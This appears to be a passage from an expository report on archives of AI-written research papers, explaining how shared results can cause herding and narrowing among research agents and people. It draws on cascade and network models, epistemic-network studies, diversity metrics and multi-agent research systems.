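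### Let everyone in, or filter first?

Some researchers would prefer archives to admit papers freely and judge them afterwards. In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, Hahn objects to arXiv's rejection of a submission for not containing enough original or substantive research. Hahn argues that other researchers are supposed to assess that, and that preprint servers exist to let them do so quickly and openly.

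This argument is stronger for archives that agents read. A filter that selects for originality and importance will tend to reject failed experiments and repeat tests, which later agents need to avoid dead ends and recognise false claims. A filter may also reject sound work because a machine wrote it.

AI-written papers won't disappear if the main servers refuse them. *preprint servers of AI generated papers* argues for a separate server that openly accepts them, because useful findings would otherwise have nowhere to be posted and machine-written papers would end up on servers meant for people anyway. It also notes that OSF Preprints, a general preprint service, doesn't welcome papers written entirely or mostly by AI.

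GenRxiv is one attempt at such a server. Authors must be people with an ORCID iD, a permanent identification number for researchers, and must promise that they have checked their work for accuracy. They don't have to say what the AI did. These rules make submission easy and leave a named person responsible, but readers miss information that could help them decide what to check. For example, an agent that knew the same model had written five papers with the same finding would have reason to trust their agreement less.

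The main argument for filtering is that attention is limited. arXiv's moderators spend time on a bad paper even if they reject it, while good papers wait in the same queue. According to RMF24, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says he can no longer look through all of each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the valuable ones. Agents can read faster, but an agent that takes only the top five search results can easily miss a good paper among many weak ones. Filtering early also stops an error before anyone builds on it, which is much easier than tracing it through several generations of papers.

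A site called Hexagon hosts work that isn't ready for a preprint server. According to RMF24, it collects "pre-preprints", AI-generated papers that the scientific community still has to verify and understand. Buzzard complains that some AI-written mathematics is badly explained even when it may be right. Checking the proof by computer wouldn't make the explanation clearer.

Another option is to keep everything on one server but label it. *The Preprint Evolution* (Bedin, 2026) proposes this for astronomy, where researchers often have to follow several versions of the same unreviewed paper. Peer-reviewed papers would go into one stream and drafts into another, and readers could ignore the drafts. The proposal concerns papers by human scientists, but an archive for agents could use finer labels, such as "code rerun" or "result repeated on new data". An agent looking for a method to build on could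 then search only papers with the stronger labels, while one looking for untested ideas or recorded failures could search them all.

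## Why can sharing results make a group search too narrowly?

Even an archive containing only accurate papers could hold back the agents that use it by drawing too many of them to the same idea. This is one form of herding, in which researchers choose a direction because others chose it, either against their own evidence or without any. Economists, philosophers and organisation researchers modelled this problem in groups of people long before research agents existed. In their models, sensible individuals can explore too few options as a group, but experiments with real groups have given conflicting results.

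### When it makes sense to ignore your own evidence

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe people who decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, which is right with probability *p* (more than one half). Everyone can see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone indifferent between adopting and rejecting tosses a coin.

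Suppose researchers are deciding one after another whether to adopt a new method, and each has run a small pilot test that is right 60% of the time. The first researcher has nothing else to go on and follows the pilot, so the second can infer the first pilot's result from that choice. If the second pilot agrees, the second researcher makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and the second researcher tosses a coin.

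Now suppose the first two researchers both adopted the method, but the third researcher's pilot was negative. That negative result cancels the first researcher's positive one, which leaves only the second researcher's choice. It may have been a coin toss, so it is weak evidence, but it still counts for something. If the method is good, the second researcher had a 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8 chance of adopting it. If the method is bad, the chance was 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. The third researcher's estimate of the chance that the method is good is therefore

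0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%

so it makes sense to adopt the method despite the negative pilot. With a positive pilot, the third researcher would of course adopt it too. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from the third one's choice and faces exactly the same decision, as does everyone afterwards. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

A cascade can easily be wrong. If the method is good, the chance that the first two researchers both reject it is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the chance that they both adopt it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third researcher starts afresh. A cascade eventually forms, and the chance that it is the wrong one is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. For any *p*, the formula is

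chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

A single researcher relying on one pilot would be wrong 40% of the time, so a line of a thousand researchers does barely better than one. If 41 researchers pooled their pilots and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The line has far more evidence than those 41 researchers, but almost none of it affects anyone's decision.

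Cascades also start quickly. After ten people, the chance that one hasn't started is below 0.1%. But they are fragile, because a thousand adoptions contain no more evidence than the first two. In the example, two adoptions make the method 63% likely to be good. If someone then published a negative pilot, a researcher whose own pilot was also negative would put the chance at 43% and reject the method, however many people had already adopted it.

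### Do papers show choices or evidence?

The people in this model can't see each other's evidence, whereas papers usually report it. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a version in which everyone can see the earlier signals. A person may still follow the majority against their own signal, but later people can see that signal too, and a long enough run of contrary signals changes everyone's behaviour. An archive in which agents published every test, including the failures, shouldn't produce a lasting cascade of this kind.

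The model better fits how agents choose topics. A paper reports what an agent found when it tested an idea, but it may not explain why the agent passed over the alternatives. If an archive has twelve papers on one approach and two on another, a later agent might reasonably infer that the first is more promising. But if ten of the twelve agents chose it because of the first two papers, their choices add very little evidence that it is promising, even though their results may be useful. Near-duplicates in the search results could make the approach look even more popular.

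An agent may have its own reasons to think an idea would work, but if it drops the idea because it trusts an archived report that it failed, later agents never see those reasons.

In Agent alphaXiv's smaller trials, agents crowded around an early leader when they could see each other's scores. This needs a different explanation, because the scores gave them evidence and didn't just show them what other agents had chosen.

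### Climbing the nearest hill together

A group can search too narrowly even if everyone sees exactly how well each idea works. David Lazer and Allan Friedman showed this in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), using a simulated landscape in which each point is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. On their own, agents in such models see only solutions close to their current one, so they climb by small improvements. They can get stuck on a low peak, where every small change makes things worse. They can also see the solutions of the agents they are connected to, and copy the best of these if it beats everything nearby.

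For a small example, take ten solutions in a row:

| Solution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 30 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

Agent A starts at solution 2, B at 5 and C at 6. In each round, all three look at the solutions one step to either side and at the agents they are connected to, then move at the same time. C is at the bottom of the slope that leads to the best solution, but the next step up scores only 45. If C can see A's score of 50, it copies A and leaves the slope. If the agents instead form a line, with B in the middle, C can't see A and keeps climbing.

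| Round | Scores of A, B and C if all are connected | Scores of A, B and C in a line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50, 20, 30 | 50, 20, 30 |
| 1 | 60, 50, 50 | 60, 50, 45 |
| 2 | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 70 |
| 3 | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 70, 90 |
| 4 | 60, 60, 60 | 70, 90, 90 |
| 5 | 60, 60, 60 | 90, 90, 90 |

The connected group is slightly ahead after the first round, but it never gets past 60. Although C didn't misread anything, it gave up an unfinished idea for one that was ahead at the time. A MAP-Elites archive might have kept C's first solution despite its low score, if that solution's features put it in a different cell from A's.

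Lazer and Friedman concluded that the more efficiently a network spreads information, the worse the group does in the long run. But their agents copied by a fixed rule that people don't have to follow.

### Experiments with people

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on real groups and got the opposite result. Their paper *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) describes 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a complex problem. The landscape was a 100-by-100 grid with one main peak among many smaller bumps. Slow networks were supposed to have the advantage on this sort of problem, yet groups did better in networks that spread information efficiently.

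Mason and Watts attribute this to how people decided when to explore, which depended partly on the network and on how much better the highest peak was than the others. A simulated agent that always copies a better neighbour can't adjust this way.

A network can also be efficient when each member sees only part of what the group has found. In a talk on a similar game, Mason (2011) described players who could each see the choices and earnings of three others. Information can cross such a network in a few steps, whereas a paper on a shared server can reach the whole group at once. Mason also found that individual players earned more by copying others' solutions, but the group did better if players explored.

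Other experiments give Lazer and Friedman some support. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), Mason, Jones and Goldstone had people guess numbers and see their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to settle on similar answers even when a different answer was just as good. Networks made up of local cliques did best on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-distance links did better on problems that needed less.

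In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) report on 16 data science competitions in which participants tried to build better statistical models, a task much closer to what research agents do. They varied how efficiently information travelled between participants, and the groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. This result matches Lazer and Friedman's, possibly because the participants, much like simulated agents, adopted a new solution only if it was better than the one they had. But the task also differed from Mason and Watts's game in other ways, so we can't tell from the two experiments which difference mattered.

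### Copying and collaborating

How people use the information they receive may explain much of the disagreement. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that inefficient networks did better when people copied the best solution they could see, while efficient networks did better when people copied the most common one. When people copy the most common solution, a single solution that leads early can't attract everyone, because it has to be common before others adopt it.

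In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) study groups whose members can also help one another without copying. They placed 16 simulated agents on a landscape like Mason and Watts's and gave each agent one of 100 skills. An agent could see the solutions next to its own and a few more distant ones that matched its skill. When it copied, it moved to a neighbour's solution if that was the best one in view, whereas when it collaborated, it stayed where it was and learned which steps its neighbours' skills would reveal from there. Akçakır and colleagues compare collaboration to Einstein's conversation with his friend Michele Besso, who reminded him of an idea of Ernst Mach's that helped Einstein solve his own problem.

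They averaged the results of a thousand simulated runs. On landscapes with many peaks, groups that only copied found a worse best solution than the same agents working alone. Groups that collaborated did better than either. The best network depended on the mix:

- If agents mostly copied, a line did better than a network in which everyone was connected, as in Lazer and Friedman's model.
- If they mostly collaborated, the fully connected network did better, as in Mason and Watts's experiments.

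Copying raised the average member's score but lowered the best score. Which matters more depends on the purpose. A research community often needs only one agent to find a good method, since the others can read about it afterwards, so losing the best solution would usually be worse than having a lower average.

The order of collaborating and copying also mattered. Akçakır and colleagues let groups collaborate for some of ten rounds and copy for the rest. After even one round of collaboration, the fully connected network beat the line on both the best and the average score. Once the agents had finished exploring, fast copying brought everyone up to the leader's level. Similarly, if A, B and C in the earlier example with ten solutions had ignored each other for three rounds, C would have reached 90 alone and the other two could have copied it in the fourth round, one round sooner than in the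 line.

An archive of papers is better suited to copying than to collaboration in this sense. A later agent can read a paper to learn what its author did, but can't get advice from it on the next step in its own unfinished project. In the AutoScientists experiment, agents could comment on each other's proposals, which is closer to what Besso did. The team did better with comments than without them, which fits the model, though the evidence comes from very few runs.

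The simulation is a limited guide to research. Akçakır and colleagues distributed skills at random, so every skill was equally useful on average, and collaboration carried no penalty. When they limited how many others each agent could consult, collaboration and dense networks both became less valuable, but the main pattern remained.

### Giving up on a good method

In the landscape models, an agent can measure exactly how good a solution is. Real experiments are noisy, so a group that shares its results may abandon the best method after some unlucky results. Zollman (2007) studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each scientist repeatedly tests whichever method seems best, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. Once everyone has stopped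 testing a method, the group learns nothing more about it, even if it is the best one.

Suppose everyone knows that an old treatment cures half of all patients. A new one cures 60%, but four scientists know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%. Each starts with odds of 1.2 to 1 (about 55%) that the new treatment is better, and tries it on ten patients. Every cure multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5. The scientists, A, B, C and D, are arranged in a ring, and each sees only their own results and those of their two neighbors. A's neighbors are B and D.

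| Scientist | Cures out of 10 | Confidence in the new treatment if everyone sees all results | Confidence in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 35% | 35% |
| B | 6 | 35% | 73% |
| C | 5 | 35% | 35% |
| D | 3 | 35% | 19% |

If all the results are shared, the scientists count 19 cures and 21 failures and go back to the old treatment. They then learn nothing more about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. In the ring, B hasn't seen D's unlucky results and keeps using the new treatment. If B cures six of the next ten patients, A and C see this, their confidence returns to 55%, and they start using the new treatment again. If A, B and C then each cure six out of ten, D goes back to it too.

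Keeping results from some of the group can also slow its learning. If every scientist had cured six out of ten patients in the first round, the fully connected group would have been 97% confident in the new treatment, compared with 93% in the ring. Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off on a larger scale, where communities whose members knew less about each other's results were in some circumstances more likely to reach the right conclusion, but took longer.

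The group goes wrong because it stops gathering evidence about the new treatment too soon. This differs from an informational cascade because everyone can see the evidence and responds to it correctly.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses the history of peptic ulcer research as a real example. Some doctors suspected early in the twentieth century that bacteria caused ulcers, but most researchers lost interest after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Many other things influenced that research, so the example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

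Zollman argues that a community should keep different approaches alive long enough to test them properly, but not so long that it can never agree. It can do this by limiting the information scientists receive, or by having scientists who start with strong opinions and need a lot of evidence to change their minds. Either can help, but combining them can make the disagreement last too long and leave the group worse off than either would alone. A designer who gave AI agents stubborn starting beliefs and also restricted what they could read might therefore keep them disagreeing for too long.

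### How hard does the problem have to be?

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how widely Zollman's result applies. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), they varied the number of scientists and the difference between the methods' success rates, and the benefit of limiting communication often disappeared. It appears mainly on hard problems, where the methods are nearly equally successful or the group has little data. On easier problems, a connected group is unlikely to be misled, so limiting communication mostly slows it down.

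The four scientists can show why. The table gives the chance that a fully connected group abandons the better treatment after its first round:

| Cure rate of the new treatment | Cure rate it would have if it were worse than the old one | Patients in the first round | Chance that the group gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 40 | 7% |
| 60% | 40% | 400 | Less than 0.01% |
| 51% | 49% | 40 | 18% |

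The extra patients in the second row could come from larger trials or from having 40 scientists instead of four. Either way, sharing everything carries almost none of this particular risk. In the third row, the treatments are so similar that a little bad luck is enough to lead a group to the wrong choice, though the group also loses less by making it.

Research agents face both kinds of problem. On AgentRxiv's benchmark, a method that was ten points better than the others would be obvious, but noise in the test could easily hide a one-point advantage. Agents usually can't tell in advance how large the difference will be. Zollman (2025) reviews the field and concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe, because the effect depends so much on the learning problem and the community.

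### Waiting for someone else's results

The scientists in Zollman's model always test the method that currently looks best to them, without considering whether they could save effort by leaving the testing to someone else. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, study people who do consider this. The more these people can learn from their neighbours, the less they experiment themselves, so total information falls as the network becomes denser. But a denser network also lets them see discoveries sooner, so they do best with an intermediate number of connections.

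This could apply to an archive that serves separate organisations. If an experiment costs thousands of dollars and reading about it costs a few cents, each organisation has a reason to wait for another to run it. Agents that belong to one developer have less reason to wait, because the developer pays for all the experiments and can tell some agents to run them. Even so, an agent told to get the best result on a limited budget might spend that budget improving a published method, as the players in Mason's game did.

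### Larger communities of agents

Designers of agent communities have begun to take these models seriously but haven't yet tested them properly. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a community of some ten thousand research agents that compete for computing power through grant proposals. The paper warns that communities sharing every result immediately tend to converge early, sometimes on the wrong answer. The agents therefore present results at occasional internal conferences, which gives different approaches some time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead. This resembles the strategy of exploring first and copying later.

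The community still concentrated on one topic. A person asked it only to improve the first stage of training for language models, but its laboratories converged on building a large model from a smaller, already trained one. One laboratory reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing. Several others that had never exchanged messages tested a related claim and disagreed about it. So agents can work on the same topic without agreeing on the answer.

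It is hard to say how much the agents' reading contributed to this concentration, because the person in charge also narrowed the subject by writing later calls for proposals in response to the laboratories' papers. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their community with an unorganised one that has the same computing budget, and they leave open how often the agents should communicate.

*Scientific Liquidity Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a scientific community more abstractly. Agents choose whether to research, publish, collaborate or replicate, and fixed rules determine whether they succeed. A run with ten agents produced 68 papers, and a longer run with 18 agents produced 274. But both runs had the same kind of shared publication registry, so they can't show what happens when agents share more or less.

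The problems in this simulation also make the kind of trap that Lazer and Friedman describe unlikely. Each problem depends on earlier ones, and the agents eventually solved every problem within reach of their group's disciplines. No mediocre solution could keep them from a better one. However, the agents might have had trouble correcting an early mistake, because they could replicate only the 20 most recent papers, and none of the six recorded replications succeeded.

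### When sharing is likely to do harm

Most of these results are compatible once you account for their different conditions. The table combines findings from different models and experiments, and no single study has varied all of these conditions together.

| Condition | Sharing is more likely to help | Sharing is more likely to harm |
|---|---|---|
| What others can see | The evidence from every test | Choices without the evidence |
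| Shape of the problem | Small improvements lead to the best solution | Small improvements often lead to a mediocre solution |
| Quality of the evidence | Large differences and plenty of data | Small differences and little data |
| Response to a better result | Using it to improve one's own approach | Dropping one's own approach to copy it |
| Timing | After the alternatives have had a fair trial | Before the alternatives have had time to develop |
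| Who runs the experiments | Agents keep testing even when they can read others' results | Agents wait for others to pay for the tests |

How much the agents differ probably matters too. If they all start with similar ideas, delaying communication helps less, because they may improve the same kind of solution independently.

AgentRxiv met several of the conditions for harm, including immediate sharing and small differences between methods, yet agents did better with the archive than without it. This doesn't contradict the theory, because an agent that works alone also gets stuck, and a follow-up paper can combine two ideas instead of copying one. The runs may also have been too short to show a loss, since the groups that share fastest in Lazer and Friedman's model are ahead at first and fall behind only later. Forty papers may not be enough to tell whether an archive is leading agents to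 the best method or just to the nearest good one.

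## Has automated research narrowed, and what keeps it broad?

Research narrows when the variety of questions or methods it covers falls. Automated research repeats itself a lot, but repetition alone doesn't show narrowing. If agents proposed similar ideas from the start, an archive may have changed nothing. To show that an archive narrowed their work, researchers would have to measure variety with and without it, and most studies haven't made that comparison.

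### Measuring variety

One measure of breadth is the average distance between papers' embeddings. The distance between two papers is usually 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 for identical embeddings and 1 for embeddings at right angles. If the average over all pairs falls, the papers have become more alike.

Another measure sorts the papers into topics and calculates the effective number of topics. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of papers in each topic, then

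effective number = exp(−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …))

The quantity in the outer brackets, including the minus sign, is the entropy, which is highest when all topics have equal shares. A hundred papers spread evenly over ten topics score exactly 10. With 91 papers in one topic and one in each of the other nine, the entropy is about 0.50 and the score is only about 1.65, even though all ten topics are still present.

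The two measures can rank archives differently. Suppose papers on the same topic have a distance of 0:

| Archive of 100 papers | Average distance | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Two topics with 50 papers each, at a distance of 0.8 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Ten topics with 10 papers each, all at a distance of 0.4 | 0.36 | 10 |

The two-topic archive has the larger average distance because its topics are so far apart. A study that reports only one of these numbers could therefore miss a change.

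The score can also fall without anything disappearing. If agents added 900 papers on one topic to an archive with ten papers on each of ten topics, the effective number of topics would fall from 10 to 1.65, although every earlier paper would still be available. An agent could search for one of the smaller topics and find it as easily as before, but an agent that browsed recent papers for inspiration would mostly see papers on the largest topic.

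It makes more sense to measure variety among ideas that have passed some test of quality, because high variety isn't valuable by itself. A system that proposed ideas at random would score very well on variety, but in DeepScientist's trial, randomly chosen ideas had a success rate of effectively zero.

### The archive or the model?

Agents may write similar papers because they read the same archive. But copies of one language model also start with the same knowledge and habits, so they may propose the same idea without reading each other's papers.

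Suppose ten scientists with different training would cover ten topics. Ten copies of one model would cover four if they couldn't read each other's work, and three if they shared an archive. The shared model would then account for six of the seven lost topics, and closing the archive would recover only one.

An early sign of the model's role comes from a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, which collected 4,000 research ideas from a language model. According to Asaria and colleagues, only about 5% of those ideas, or roughly 200, were not duplicates.

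The 5% depends partly on how many ideas the researchers requested. If a model picked at random from the same 200 ideas each time, 4,000 requests would almost certainly produce all 200, so 5% of the results would be distinct. But the first 200 requests would produce about 127 different ideas, or 63%. The limit may therefore barely affect a system that needs a dozen ideas, even though it constrains one that asks for thousands.

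### Separate agents with the same ideas

Newer models can still converge when they work separately. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI laboratory that studies defects in diamond. The defects behave like tiny magnets, which the laboratory controls with microwave pulses and reads with light. Its "proposer" agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each received a short description of the equipment and had to find a mathematically substantial question in machine learning or information science for which the physics was essential. None could see the others' proposals.

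A "principal investigator" agent, which ran on GPT-6, judged the proposals in batches and could reject a whole batch. In about 30 hours, it rejected 75 proposals because they were already known, logically flawed, unimportant or impossible to test with the equipment. After twelve assessments in a row without an accepted proposal, a "manager" agent reviewed the rejections and listed the recurring ideas, which had accounted for 52 of the 56 fresh proposals up to then.

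Agents can't copy proposals they haven't seen, so something else made them converge. The shared model is an obvious candidate, but the proposers also worked from the same instructions, equipment and published literature. The procedure may have contributed too. The laboratory started ten proposers at a time and stopped the rest once five had answered, which would favour the ideas that come quickest. The figure of 52 out of 56 is also less striking if the manager's list was long, because a long enough list would cover almost any set of proposals.

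### Small steps in AgentRxiv

Schmidgall and Moor found some novelty in AgentRxiv's better-performing papers, but they describe the discoveries as mostly "perturbations of existing algorithms". An earlier study had found plagiarism in up to 24% of papers from automated research systems. Three plagiarism detectors found no copying in the abstracts of AgentRxiv's best papers, but such tools can't detect an old idea in new words.

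Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, the best method from the single laboratory, shows how hard novelty is to judge. It resembles self-consistency, a method that generates several lines of reasoning and picks the most common answer, and another that combines steps from different lines. A search with OpenAI's Deep Research tool found four more similar methods, including one that also uses the model's confidence to weigh its answers. Schmidgall and Moor still think the method is potentially novel because its combination differs from all of these.

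Novel papers can still lack variety, since forty papers could each contain something new and all be versions of one idea. The sequels to Meta-Mirror Prompting and Progressive Confidence Cascade suggest that the archive led some projects to make small revisions to earlier work. But the research direction was also very narrow. Agents that can only change how a model reasons about one set of mathematics problems will produce similar papers with or without an archive.

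The run without archive access could have helped separate these explanations, but Schmidgall and Moor compared only its accuracy with that of the original run, not the variety of its ideas. People had set the general directions in Agent alphaXiv too, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, so its familiar topics leave the same uncertainty.

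### Many fields, one way in

A tool can cover many fields and still draw on a narrow part of each one's literature. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist and visiting researcher at Anthropic, developed BootLoops, a toolkit that works with Anthropic's Claude. It looks for unsolved problems in different fields that have a similar mathematical structure, then applies methods from mathematics, physics or computer science. The UA.News article *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints*, citing *Science News*, reports that researchers used the toolkit to prepare the 36 preprints within three months. One is about the evolutionary tree of humans and other apes, another is about ranking US health insurance plans, and a third catalogues stress and tone in more than 6,000 languages.

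This work looks very broad when grouped by field, but it might look much narrower when grouped by method, because using the toolkit means looking for a familiar kind of mathematics in each field. The effective number of topics would depend on whether topics were defined by field or by method.

BootLoops also tends to rely on older, frequently cited research, which may narrow the range of topics it searches for, UA.News reports. This could happen without any archive of AI-written papers. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and their ideas probably appear more often in a language model's training data. People who know the tool have observed this tendency, but there is no figure for how strong it is. According to Schwartz, a model can identify what it can calculate but not always which questions matter to a field, so scientists in each field still have to choose them.

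### A case where sharing added breadth

SwarmWorld, a 2026 experiment from MIT, comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing, although its agents built machines in a simulated world and didn't write papers. Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo, không cần giao tiếp* describes a map with materials such as chitin and seaweed, where 200 agents had to develop technology to help the environment withstand droughts, storms and pollution. There were four conditions:

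- Agents could talk, teach, trade, publish notes and edit each other's programs.
- Agents couldn't communicate but could inspect and copy the machines that others had left behind.
- Agents saw only physical changes, such as a new machine, and couldn't copy its program or learn who had made it.
- A hundred agents each worked alone in a separate world, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

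Envisioning reports that societies that shared a world developed a broader range of technology than isolated agents, which remained competitive only for the single strongest machine. Agents that could see existing work used it as a starting point for variations. In one exchange that Soha describes, an agent copied the program from another's chitin device, raised the humidity at which it switched on from 0.35 to 0.50, and compared the two.

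The comparison may favour the societies because it sets a whole community's technology against that of the best of a hundred individuals, and one individual has much less time to build many kinds of machine. The hundred isolated worlds together might contain more variety than the shared one.

### AI and the range of human science

The largest study of narrowing is about human scientists who use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI. For most of that period, the AI was conventional machine learning rather than chatbots or agents.

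Hao and colleagues represented each paper as an embedding of 768 numbers and measured the "diameter" of the space a batch of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. AI papers also had lower entropy, so they were less evenly spread.

A diameter that is 4.63% smaller doesn't mean 4.63% fewer topics. If the papers covered a flat disc, its area would shrink by about 9%. There is no simple way to convert either percentage into a number of lost questions.

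The narrowing doesn't seem to come from the work that follows each paper. Papers that cited an AI paper covered slightly more ground, by 3.46%, than those that cited other papers. But they cited one another 22% less often, and Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" around popular topics, whose members sometimes do overlapping work without noticing. Data availability seems to explain much of the crowding, while funding priorities had almost no relationship with where scientists used AI.

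Individual scientists still have good reasons to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who did not. Research agents may favor data-rich problems even more strongly, because most agents can test only what a computer can run.

The study compares AI papers with other papers from the same sciences, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers less than it used to. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, so phrases like "neural network" in their abstracts could bring their embeddings closer even when their subjects differ. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish what AI adoption causes, and they call their results for generative AI preliminary. The study also can't isolate the effect of an archive, because scientists with and without AI tools read the same literature.

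### Separate proposers and a list of used ideas

Keeping agents apart can stop them from following one another, but it doesn't always make their ideas more varied. Station isolates newcomers for their first 20 ticks. In the diamond laboratory, the proposers were already working separately, and their ideas were still similar.

The manager's list of recurring ideas seems to be what helped. The manager added these ideas to the proposers' instructions as things to avoid, and the next nine proposals explored seven new directions. If each proposal belongs to one direction, the effective number of directions is between 6.2 and 6.6.

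A list can do more than separation. For example, suppose there are 11 possible ideas, and each proposer has a 50% chance of choosing the model's favourite and a 5% chance of choosing each of the others.

| Ten proposers | Different ideas on average |
|---|---|
| Working independently | 5.0 |
| Working independently, with the favourite ruled out | 6.5 |
| Each assigned a different idea | 10 |

Independent proposers would eventually cover the ideas if the laboratory could run enough of them. A hundred would cover nearly all 11, but about 50 of those would propose the favourite.

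The laboratory evidence, though, only compares proposals from before and after the list was introduced. No control group continued without the list, and nine proposals are too few to show whether the model would have started repeating a new set of ideas. The list also forced the agents away from the old ideas, so we would expect them to stop proposing those.

The approach also has drawbacks. The laboratory had to generate and reject dozens of proposals before the manager made its list, and a list can rule out too much. The investigator finally accepted a revised version of a rejected proposal, which a system that permanently discarded every rejected idea would have missed. That question led to a proof of how many calibration measurements the laboratory needs to predict the defects' response to a whole family of pulse sequences.

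This suggests that an archive of past work can broaden research as well as narrow it. Agents will tend to cluster around existing work if they search the archive for something to improve, but they may spread out if they use it to see what to avoid.

### Assigning starting directions

A coordinator can also give agents different starting points. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), a "Shepherd" agent launches waves of search agents and decides which earlier solution each will start from, what kind of agent it will be, and what to tell it. An "optimizer" inherits the whole conversation of the agent whose solution it continues. An "explorer" gets the files but not the conversation, so it doesn't inherit its predecessor's reasons for favoring one approach. The Shepherd can also pass on a relevant finding from another agent without sharing every finding with every agent.

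The weak point of assigning directions is the coordinator. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it may well choose the same few directions they would have chosen themselves. Asaria and colleagues object more generally that a planner must know in advance which questions will be productive, which in research is mostly unknown. Assigned directions probably work best where people can list the main alternatives beforehand, such as known families of algorithms.

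### Filtering for novelty

A novelty filter lets agents propose anything, then discards proposals that are too similar to the rest. NewsBreak's *Evaluating AI Research Agents* describes one in SwarmEvolve, a program-search system by Qile Jiang and George Em Karniadakis. SwarmEvolve runs ten swarms of 45 agents per round, and the filter keeps 30 agents in each swarm. Other agents then read the KV caches of the agents that were kept, which are the intermediate numbers a language model stores as it processes text, and combine their work into candidate programs. Jiang and Karniadakis tested the system on 21 problems in mathematics and scientific computing, but measuring the filter's contribution would require a run without it.

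A third of the agents (150 out of 450) do some work in each round that the system then discards. A filter can only compare descriptions, so it may keep two versions of the same idea because they use different words, and drop an important variation because the text barely changes. It also can't create ideas, so if all 45 agents propose much the same thing, it keeps the 30 least similar versions.

### Separate islands

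Some evolutionary systems divide their programs into islands that develop mostly separately but occasionally exchange their best programs. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes how OpenEvolve gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid. A program that scores 65 can therefore survive on one island even if another island has a program of the same kind that scores 80. A single grid would keep only the higher-scoring program, so the search could not develop the other one into something better.

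Islands slow copying but don't prevent it. Suppose ten islands form a ring, and each sends its best program to its two neighbours every 20 rounds. Even if a new program immediately becomes the best on each island it reaches, it takes five exchanges, or 100 rounds, to reach the far side of the ring. Until it arrives, the other islands can keep improving their own approaches.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) separates its islands less strictly. A persistent agent runs each island, occasionally receives the neighbours' best programs and decides whether to use them. It can also open any archived program from any island at any time. This lets an agent look for help when it gets stuck, but the islands become less separate the more often agents do so.

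Islands slow the search somewhat on easy problems. If ten islands share 1,000 tests equally, each gets 100, and several may use theirs to find the same improvement. Islands also prevent only one cause of narrowing, agents copying each other too soon. If every island runs on the same model, they may all arrive at the same idea separately, as the diamond laboratory's proposers did.

### Mixing models

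Using several language models is the most direct way to deal with the habits agents share when they run on the same model. But it may help less than expected. Asaria and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents tend to be alike even when their models come from different families. Companies do, after all, train their models on much of the same public text.

In the example with 11 ideas, suppose five of the ten proposers used a second model that had the same favourite idea but ten different alternatives. The group would cover 5.5 ideas on average instead of 5.0. If the second model's favourite were also different, the group would cover 6.5, the same as when the favourite is ruled out in the original example.

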